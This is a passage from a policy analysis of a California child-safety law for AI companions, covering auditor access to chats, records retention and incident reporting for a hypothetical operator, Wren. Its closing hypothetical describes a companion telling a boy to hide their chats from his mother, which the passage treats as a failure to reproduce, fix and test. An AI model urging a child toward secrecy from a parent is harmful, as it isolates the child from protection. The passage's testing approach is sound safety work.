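Auditors are entitled to all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, but operators can require them to read it on site without taking copies. The law doesn't specify whether this documentation includes users' conversations. Auditors can do a great deal without the conversations by opening test accounts, checking settings and reading logs that contain no messages.

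To find crises that Wren's detector misses, it is better to plant simulated crises in test accounts, and to review real chats only from people who have agreed to it, than to read users' chats at random. At the rates assumed earlier, only about one unflagged user in 6,600 is a missed case, so an auditor could read the private messages of 1,000 of these users and probably find none. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed donated chats on the researchers' own machines, without sending them to an outside AI company, and auditors could do the same.

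Operators must keep the audit documentation for as long as the companion is available, plus five years. Wren should therefore leave users' chats out of those files, or a conversation it had promised to delete after 90 days could stay on file for a decade.

### Reporting incidents

From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that admit children in California to let anyone report a child safety incident to them directly. The attorney general must open a separate public channel for complaints by 1 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for operators to answer reports and doesn't require them to pass reports on to the state. GovBuddy's summary of the law mentions an annual public report by the attorney general, but the enacted text doesn't.

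A low number of reports can mean that a product is safe or that users can't find the reporting form. In eSafety's review, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material in three months, while Nomi confirmed two. Chub AI's terms of service didn't mention self-harm, so users couldn't report such material as a breach of a self-harm rule. Wren should publish its number of users, how many reports it receives and confirms, and how quickly it responds.

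Suppose a mother reports that Wren's companion told her son to hide their chats from her. Wren should acknowledge the report and check whether the boy is in danger. With the family's permission, it can then rerun the conversation 100 times with the same model version, instructions and memories.

If the companion urges secrecy in seven of those runs, the problem is repeatable, and Wren should look for other children who received similar messages. After the repair, 100 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, so Wren should run several hundred more. It should then add the conversation, without the boy's details, to the tests that every later version must pass, and tell his mother what it found.
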